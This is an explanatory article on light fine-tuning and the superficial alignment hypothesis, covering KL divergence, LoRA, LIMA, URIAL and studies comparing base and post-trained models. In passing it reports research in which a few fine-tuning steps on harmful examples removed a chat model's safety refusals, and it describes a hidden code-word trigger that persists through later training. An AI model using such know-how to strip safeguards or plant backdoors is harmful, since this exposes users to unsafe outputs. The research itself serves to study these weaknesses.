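# Keeping language models close to their pretrained distribution through light fine-tuning

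## What fine-tuning changes and how closeness to the base model is measured

Light fine-tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant with as little further training as necessary. A model pretrained on trillions of words can write in almost any style on almost any subject, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change this by training it further on example conversations, and they disagree about how much of this training is wise. Some want very little, so that the assistant keeps the original model's variety, breadth and well-calibrated uncertainty. Some of them also hold that little is needed, because knowledge and ability come from pretraining and later training mainly selects a format and style (the superficial alignment hypothesis). Critics reply that lightly trained behaviour is easily removed, or that the amount of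 training is the wrong thing to focus on.

### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Given any text, it assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a continuation gives the probability of the whole continuation. The pretrained distribution is the base model's set of probabilities for every possible continuation of a text.

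Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" A base model may well continue with "Canberra". It also gives real probability to a second quiz question, to four multiple-choice options and to a joke from a forum, since all of these follow such questions on web pages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves probability towards the plain answer. The developer collects prompts with suitable responses and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that those responses become more probable. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the quantity that training drives down, the cross-entropy loss, token by token:

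L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the response. The sum covers only the response tokens, with the prompt serving as context. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 nats to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0, so the tokens the model was least likely to write have the most influence on training.

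Nothing in this formula rewards staying near the base model. If the data contain only one response to a prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives that response all the probability, so any probability on other good answers raises the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) point out in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that with small datasets, the loss favours the few responses present at the expense of other plausible ones. In plain SFT, the tuned model stays near the base model because training starts there and stops before the model has moved very far.

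How far fine-tuning moves a model from its base depends mostly on the number of examples, the number of epochs (passes through the examples) and the learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights. The program makes one adjustment per batch of examples, so 5,000 examples in batches of 16 give about 310 adjustments per epoch. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) varied such settings one at a time on four commercial datasets. Using few examples and making few passes are both ways to keep fine-tuning light, but they had different effects. When 10,000 different examples replaced repeated passes over 5,000, with the same total amount of training, the loss on held-out examples fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. With 5,000 examples, held-out loss reached its lowest point by about the second epoch and then rose through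 the eighth.

Many developers leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling constant. Rank limits how complex the change can be, but only loosely. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered held-out loss by no more than 0.010 nats, and going beyond 64 gained almost nothing. LoRA at rank 64 trained between 3% and 13% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. One reason may be that the adapters leave much of their capacity unused. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that standard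 LoRA updates have an effective rank far below the one set. Rank may matter more for forgetting, since *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that rank controlled how much the model forgot.

What counts as a low learning rate also differs between the two methods, and a cautious rate for LoRA would be too high for full fine-tuning. In the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues, the best rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the ratio at ten.

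SFT is usually only the first part of post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining. Preference training, most often done by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses examples that pair a better response with a worse one to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

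In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers call this on-policy training because the answers come from the model being trained, whereas ordinary SFT uses text from other sources.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Suppose a base model gives three possible continuations the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after fine-tuning the same continuations have 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Two numbers describe what happened. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

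H(P) = −Σ P(i) ln P(i)

It falls from 1.03 nats to 0.61, so the tuned model is more predictable. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln[P(i)/Q(i)]

With the base model as P and the tuned model as Q, the three terms are −0.235, 0.208 and 0.277, which add up to 0.25 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.20 nats, since the measure generally depends on the direction. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. The table compares this case with two other ways the same base model might have changed.

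| Tuned probabilities | Entropy | KL, base to tuned | KL, tuned to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 (sharpened) | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.8, 0.199, 0.001 (one option nearly gone) | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (order reversed) | 1.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The middle row shows why direction matters. KL from base to tuned (forward KL) averages over what the base model would write, so it rises sharply when the tuned model almost never produces something that the base model produced a fifth of the time. KL from tuned to base (reverse KL) averages over what the tuned model writes, where the missing option hardly appears, so it stays low. A developer who limits only reverse KL can therefore lose whole families of answers while the measured change stays small. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and uses that property to draw a model towards one clear form of refusal.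 Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, apply the same description to the objective behind DPO. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forward KL predicted forgetting better than reverse KL, though reverse KL came close.

Entropy alone can't show whether a tuned model has stayed close to its base model. In the bottom row of the table, the two models have the same entropy but give high probability to different outputs.

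The KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Researchers cannot compute this sum over all possible texts, so they compare the two models' probabilities on selected prompts and responses, and the selection can decide the result. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, averages KL from the reference model at each token position and finds it high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. A figure for "KL from the base model" therefore means little without the prompts used to measure it.

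### Calibration, repeated samples and forgetting

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 58 right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.02, and the ECE is 0.11. A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as would happen if it gave all 200 of these answers 64% confidence.

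Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, while model B always solves one and never solves the other. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but with 16 samples per question, model A will almost certainly solve both questions and model B will still solve only one.

Measures of output diversity compare whole answers to the same prompt. In the embedding-based version that Karouzos and colleagues use, a separate model converts each of 16 answers into a vector that represents its meaning. Diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors, which is near zero when all the answers mean much the same. Other measures, such as Self-BLEU, compare only wording. Self-BLEU counts shared words and phrases, so a higher score means less variety. The two kinds of measure can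 give opposite results. On story-writing prompts, one assistant in the open Olmo 3 family used more varied wording than its base model (0.80 against 0.23 on a measure of varied wording) but told more similar stories (0.20 against 0.54 on embedding-based diversity).

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) defines forgetting as answering a question correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, and adjusts the count for changes that random guessing would produce. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for gains and losses that shows how overall accuracy can hide forgetting. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before training, then gets 10 of those wrong and 10 others right afterward, its accuracy is still 70% even though it has forgotten 14% of what it got right.

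### Five meanings of "shallow"

Writers on fine-tuning use "shallow" or "superficial" to mean at least five things: little training, a small change in outputs, few changed weights, a change confined to the first words of an answer, and behaviour that is easily undone. None of these implies any of the others, but it is easy to confuse them, especially by assuming that behaviour learned with little training is easily undone.

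A small amount of training can change a model's outputs a great deal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant from Meta, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. On a test of harmful requests, the share of its responses that were harmful rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Six updates were enough to undo most of the model's refusals, even though Meta's own training had been substantial, with both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

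Conversely, a long training run can leave a model's outputs nearly unchanged. Suppose a developer samples a million answers from a model and trains the model on them for one pass. The model's expected loss on text drawn from its own distribution is already at its minimum, so the weight updates cancel out apart from noise.

Counting weights is also a poor way to measure closeness to the base model. Thinking Machines found that LoRA at rank 1 learned mathematics by reinforcement learning as well as full fine-tuning did. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that adapter has about 3 million trainable numbers, fewer than one for every 2,000 weights in the model. It still changes many weights, because the product BA adds something to nearly every entry of the matrices it modifies. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning updates appeared to leave many weights untouched because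 bfloat16, a coarse number format, rounds very small changes away. The same training in a finer format performed identically and left no such pattern. They also saw large shifts in weights without forgetting, and forgetting after small shifts.

Safety tuning can change a model mainly at the start of its answers, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. They compared aligned Llama and Gemma models with their base versions along harmful answers and found much higher KL divergence over the first few tokens than later on. Such a change can look tiny when averaged over the whole answer. Suppose a base model opens with a word of compliance 90% of the time and a word of refusal 10% of the time, and tuning reverses the two. The KL divergence at the first token is then 1.76 nats. If the other 199 tokens of the answer have the same conditional probabilities as before, the average is below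 0.01 nats per token, even though most users now get a refusal instead of compliance. The opening words can have this large an effect on the rest of the answer. When Qi and colleagues made the untuned Llama-2-7B base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any training.

A small change in outputs can also be hard to remove. Suppose a model has learned to switch to French whenever a prompt contains one rare code word. Its KL divergence from the base model is close to zero on ordinary prompts. Later training on ordinary prompts does little to change this behavior directly, so it may well persist.

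### Base model and starting model

Every fine-tuning run begins from a checkpoint, the starting model. Papers often call this "the base model" even when it has already been through post-training. The language experiments in *RL's Razor* start from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an assistant made by Alibaba, so a low KL divergence in that study shows only that the tuned model stayed near that assistant, which may already have left the pretrained distribution. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) likewise runs its sweeps of training-set size and epochs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. O'Neill and colleagues list Qwen3-8B among their base models, but before they tune it, it scores 0.78 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. That score is suspiciously high for a pure text predictor and probably reflects earlier post-training.

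Earlier post-training can hide the effect of SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on the same instruction data and had them continue short stories. In five of them, Self-BLEU rose from between 9 and 14 to between 22 and 25, which means that the stories grew more alike. Qwen-3-8B started at 24.9 and ended at 22.3. Testing only that model would have suggested that SFT doesn't reduce variety in stories, but more likely, earlier post-training had already reduced it. For this reason, Klypa and Cherednichenko recommend using models without prior alignment to study SFT.

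Fine-tuning can move a model away from its starting checkpoint and back towards the base model. In the Olmo 3 family, SFT for the Instruct model starts from a checkpoint already trained on reasoning traces from two other models. That earlier training had removed much of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that a median 40% of the lost diversity had returned after the further round of SFT, which used data from more sources.

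Even a true base model does not represent a neutral sample of human writing. Olmo 3's base model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens and then trained on another 100 billion from a separate mix, a stage its developers call midtraining. Thinking Machines chose a Llama base model over Qwen's for its main reinforcement-learning comparisons because Qwen's pretraining data were known to improve mathematical performance, which would have made it harder to tell what the model had learned from later training.

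## The view that a little fine-tuning is enough

### LIMA and its thousand examples

By 2023 some instruction datasets held millions of examples, and companies such as OpenAI followed SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that a strong base model needs very little of this. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the pretrained distribution already includes text in which a helpful answer follows a question, and post-training gets the model to write that kind of text. They reasoned that a fairly small set of examples should therefore be enough.

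Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote 200 more and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared a helpful tone. Training was light only in the number of examples, since it ran for 15 epochs. Held-out loss did not track the quality of the answers, so the team picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 weight updates. The choice of examples also mattered. In a side experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers.

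Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4, using the April 2023 versions of all four. Because these figures include ties, GPT-4 won outright in 57% of comparisons. The workers were also judging only which answer they preferred, and a well-presented answer can win despite an arithmetic error. LIMA's thousand training examples also covered some needs very thinly. Only 13 dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

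### Assistants without the usual training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis by comparing the token probabilities of base models and their tuned versions. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 queries. At each position in each answer, they gave the base model the same query and preceding words, and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "cannot", which shape an answer without supplying its facts. The differences were largest near the start of an answer.

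This count makes the two models look more alike than they are. At every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, and on its own it might have written something different from the first word. A few tokens can also determine whether an answer is right. In a 200-token answer with 7% of tokens outside the base model's top three, there are 14 such tokens, and in a maths problem one of them may be the digit that makes the answer correct.

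Lin and colleagues then built an assistant without any fine-tuning. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example exchanges written in the style of a polished assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers on a five-point scale. Mistral-7B with this prompt averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70B with the prompt also scored slightly higher than its chat version (4.74 against 4.67), but the weaker Llama-2-7B scored lower than its own (4.33 against 4.47). Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning.

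The prompt did worse on a test that Lin and colleagues had barely used. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran it on MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the released GPT-4, and most of the gap came from the follow-ups (5.04 against 9.03). This was partly because the prompt contained no follow-ups, since adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL owed much of its success to the way Lin and colleagues had generated text. When Mistral-7B-v0.2 always generated the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples in its prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. So a base model's most probable continuations already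 contain a fair amount of assistant behaviour, which random sampling obscures.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on only the answers from the LIMA dataset, replacing each prompt with an empty string. An automatic judge then compared each model's responses with those of the same model trained on the full prompt-answer pairs. Llama-2-7B trained on answers alone won 43.3% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won 2.4%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also reports that models trained without the instructions could follow instructions afterwards.

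A model trained only on answers, without the questions, can still learn to answer questions. To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it gave all such answers less probability than other kinds of continuation. Training on answers made them all more likely, which was enough for the model to use the matching ability it already had.

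The researchers also tried training on a single narrow task. Llama-2-7B trained only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons and could answer ordinary questions normally. Training on chess games did not help (2.1%). Combining the base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules brought the win rate to 24.4%. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending the answer, penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. The opponent in all these comparisons was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a thousand examples, so a win rate of 24% means the answers were recognisable, not that the model was a good assistant. Instruction data that may have been in Llama 2's pretraining probably doesn't explain these results, because OLMo-7B, whose developers did not intentionally include any, won 43.7% when trained on answers alone.

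### Adaptation measured in bits

A thousand examples, a prompt and three rules all seem small, but they are hard to compare. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compare such methods on one scale, the length of the shortest computer program that gets a given score out of a model.

A task, in their definition, consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ. What matters for the hypothesis is the version in which the program can use a model's weights, θ, without counting their length:

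C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

A program that solved math word problems from scratch would need to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, and would presumably be very long. A program that could use a language model's weights might need only a few lines of code and a hint. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks of this kind, though complex on their own, can be solved by short programs once a pretrained model is available.

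Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried three kinds of program. A data program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. An adapter program stores the trained weights of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits each. A prompt program stores some worked examples and places them before every question. Data and prompt programs use the model itself to compress their text. The compressed length of a text is about its cross-entropy loss in bits, so text that the model already expects adds very little to the length. A program's length includes its script, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

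No general algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a target. A 5,000-bit program that reaches the target shows that the complexity is at most about 5,000 bits, but a shorter one may exist. Every length in the table is therefore an upper bound. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, IFEval tests instruction following, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

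| Pretrained model | Task | Score | Shortest program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 1.2 million bits (151 KB) |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | 67.6% (best reached) | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 68.5% (best reached) | 25 million bits (3 MB) |
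| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% (best reached) | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) |

The top row is the most striking. Without help, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems, and a program of 545 bytes (4,360 bits) took the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Even that size overstates how much information the model needed. The shortest programs were mostly prompt programs, whose script alone takes 3,704 bits. If this was one of them, its compressed examples took up only about 650 bits. The model could evidently do most of the mathematics already and lacked a cue to do it.

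Getting from there to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long. The last row gives only a loose upper bound, so it is weak evidence that some skills need far longer programs. Fifty billion bits is about the size of SmolLM3 itself, which has three billion weights at 16 bits each, so this program probably stores every weight of a fully fine-tuned copy. A program could instead store the training data, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues put at about 30 million bits, and repeat the training, so the shortest program may well be more than a thousand times smaller.

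Post-training greatly shortened the programs the models needed. After its developers' own post-training, Olmo 3 7B gained almost nothing from programs longer than about 10,000 bits, whereas the pretrained version had needed millions of bits to reach its best scores. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training surfacing what the models had learned in pretraining. They add that both models' post-training data included material for these two benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect. Olmo 3's post-training also used 45 billion tokens, and whatever the model learned from them is now in θ, which doesn't count toward the program's length. A short program for a post-trained model is therefore not evidence that light post-training would have been enough.

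### Changing very few weights

We can also measure how little a model must change by counting the weights that change. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, published in November, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt a model only by setting some of its weights to zero. Their method, Deletion Tuning, works on one matrix in each layer, the gate projection, which controls how strongly signals pass through part of the layer. Each weight in this matrix gets a trainable score. During training, the program multiplies the weight by a number between 0 and 1 based on its score, and gradually pushes that number towards 0 or 1. When training ends, each weight either keeps its pretrained value or becomes zero.

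In six main runs using reinforcement learning on maths problems, Deletion Tuning zeroed less than 0.05% of all the model's weights. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. It also matched full fine-tuning on Qwen models with 7, 14 and 30 billion parameters, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained with SFT. On small models it often fell short, for example by six points on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Ordinary pruning, which removes the weights that seem to matter least, never raised accuracy by more than 2.4 points over the untuned model, so the gain came from learning which weights to remove.

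Other results fit the idea that large models need less fine-tuning. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Gan and Isola, reports that random changes to a model's weights often improve its performance on some task if the model is large, but that such improvements are extremely rare in small models. Sampling many random changes, keeping the best and combining the resulting models' answers by vote performed nearly as well as standard reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained 13 parameters, totaling 26 bytes, and brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K. That worked only with reinforcement learning. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, which weakens the case for citing these tiny adapters in support of light SFT. The choice of model probably helped too, because Qwen's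 pretraining had prepared it well for mathematics.

So a large pretrained model can gain a lot on mathematics without learning any new weight values. This doesn't show that the training was light, because Deletion Tuning used the same data and the same number of steps as full fine-tuning. The result isn't small in bits either. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.046% of the weights is about 3.7 million weights, and the compressed record of which ones to delete takes 8.4 MB, or about 70 million bits. That is longer than all but one of the programs in the table above. The Llama runs also started from instruction-tuned models, so they aren't evidence of how much it takes to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

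The number of changed weights doesn't explain how close the model stayed to its starting point. On maths prompts, Deletion Tuning kept the forward KL from the starting model at or below 0.05, while full fine-tuning reached 1.0 to 1.5 on two of the Llama models. LoRA and a method that trains a small random set of weights also drifted, by 0.4 to 1.3, and lost up to 5.4 points on other tasks. One version of the random method trained 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removed.

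Lu and colleagues also say that their method gives models new capabilities, which would count against the hypothesis. With 128 attempts per problem, untuned Qwen-7B solved 74.0% of a set of maths problems and the tuned version solved 80.1%. But a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time, so the extra six points could reflect either new abilities or ones the untuned model already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the general point that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases.

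### Do the objections survive the new definition?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores rose roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples, so every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor (about 1.6 if b were 5). The curve must flatten before it reaches 100%, but it had not flattened after a few hundred examples.

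They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems when trained on the LIMA examples and 46.5% when trained on 1,000 maths examples. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers by LIMA's own method, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens LIMA's human comparison as evidence about ability, though not the idea that a thousand examples can go a long way, since the maths-trained model also had only a thousand.

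Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that Raghavendra and colleagues read too much into the hypothesis. The definition Vergara-Browne and colleagues use includes a target score, so a task can be easy to bring to 70% and very hard to bring to 90%, and rising scores are expected. This is a fair answer on saturation, because Zhou and colleagues wrote only that a small set could "sufficiently" tune a model, not that more data would stop helping.

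But the reply leaves out half of the original hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues said that post-training teaches format, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that most of the later improvement was in reasoning. The 2026 definition ignores that distinction, because it measures only a program's length, whether the program teaches a layout, a method of calculation or a fact. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be or how high it must score, because they see no principled place to draw the line. With no threshold, and with upper bounds as the only possible measurements, an experiment can support the new claim but can hardly refute it. If researchers find no short program, they may not have looked hard enough. The definition usefully makes results comparable, but it replaces a claim about what post-training teaches with one about how many bits it takes.

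Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested the half about format more directly. They froze the internal layers of base Llama-2 models and trained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into next-token probabilities, to match the output of the corresponding chat model. This training can change which words a model prefers but not how it processes the preceding text. On tests of toxic and harmful requests, the modified model recovered everything the chat model had gained, which is consistent with much of safety training affecting mainly the first few tokens. On GSM8K, it recovered an average of 58% of the gain.

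One of their examples, a question about the total cost of three kinds of pastry, shows the remaining gap between the restyled and chat models. The base model just adds up the prices per dozen. The restyled model sets out the working, gets $204, $160 and $330 for the three kinds, and incorrectly adds them to $894. The chat model writes much the same but gives the correct total, $694. The example also shows how hard it is to separate style from ability, because the orderly layout brought the restyled model most of the way to the right answer.

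But Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that training only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B gives long programs and poor scores, and they see no reason to call only last-layer changes superficial. They are right that the last layer is a poor measure of how much information a model needs. In Llama-2-7B, that layer has about 131 million parameters, or about two billion bits at 16 bits each, and a far shorter prompt can do more because it affects every layer. However, Chen and colleagues asked whether a change in word choice could account for what post-training adds, and their finding that it cannot for mathematics still stands. A 545-byte program that raises a maths score does not contradict this finding, since the program can work by changing how the model processes the problem.

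### Enough for a score, or best

At most, the evidence shows that a small amount of data or a short program can bring a good base model to a respectable score on a chosen test, and the result depends heavily on which test is chosen. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the LIMA data, the same thousand examples that had produced answers crowd workers liked. Its maths accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 5.8%, and its harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for the chat model. In the studies that compare a lightly adapted base model with its developer's fully post-trained version, the fully post-trained version usually scores higher, by 24 points for SmolLM3 on GSM8K.

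None of this shows that light fine-tuning is better. LIMA's win over the Alpaca-trained model comes closest to direct evidence, but the two datasets differed in quality as well as size, so it mainly supports choosing examples carefully. The hypothesis also gives no reason to stop early. If fine-tuning mostly selects a format and leaves knowledge alone, a developer who trains on a million good examples when a thousand would do has wasted money but done little harm. The case for training less depends on a different premise, that further training removes something worth keeping. Lin and colleagues give one small sign that it can. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, while the fine-tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

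## The view that models should stay close to their pretrained distribution

People who want assistants to stay close to the pretrained distribution give two main reasons, usefulness and safety. They say that base models do some things better than the assistants made from them, even setting aside any loss of diversity or calibration, and experiments support this for certain tasks. They also say that a model that imitates human text may be easier to predict than one trained towards some other goal, though this claim rests mostly on argument.

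### Random numbers, games and poems

Predictability is a disadvantage in some tasks. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested several such tasks on the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and on four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe, and were trained with SFT alone, SFT and DPO, or SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

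The simplest task was to give a random whole number from 0 to 10. Across 1,500 answers, the base models were fairly even, with a mild preference for 7. The post-trained models gave 7 much more often, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. West and Potts then raised the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the next-token probabilities, until each 8-billion-parameter post-trained model had at least as much entropy as the base model. The post-trained models' numbers were still less even, apparently because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. So a user can't recover the base model's behaviour just by changing the temperature.

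When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models avoided repeats, as people do when they try to look random. They most often produced a sequence with no repeats, which a fair generator produces about once in 650 attempts. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a fair generator does.

Any programming language can generate random numbers, so the games are a better test of whether this matters. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 ten-round games against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the program checked the most likely of seven hiding places. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

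| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

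The base model did best in every column but still fell well short of random play. SFT alone lowered scores only a little in rock-paper-scissors but by 45 to 52 points in hide-and-seek, a larger drop than DPO then caused. The opponent was unusually well informed, since a human player would have to work out the model's habits from its moves. West and Potts also point out that losing these games might be good for safety, because people mostly need such strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

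For creative writing, the 70-billion-parameter models wrote four-line poems on everyday subjects. Each contest had 15 poems, five from each of three models, and crowd workers compared them in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects. The post-trained models won all four contests for pleasantness and three of the four for preference. Their poems were also more alike: all five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep began with the word "Softly". But four subjects is a very small sample. And if readers mostly prefer the pleasant poem, a company making an assistant for them has a reason to accept poems that are less original and more alike.

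### Predicting what people will do

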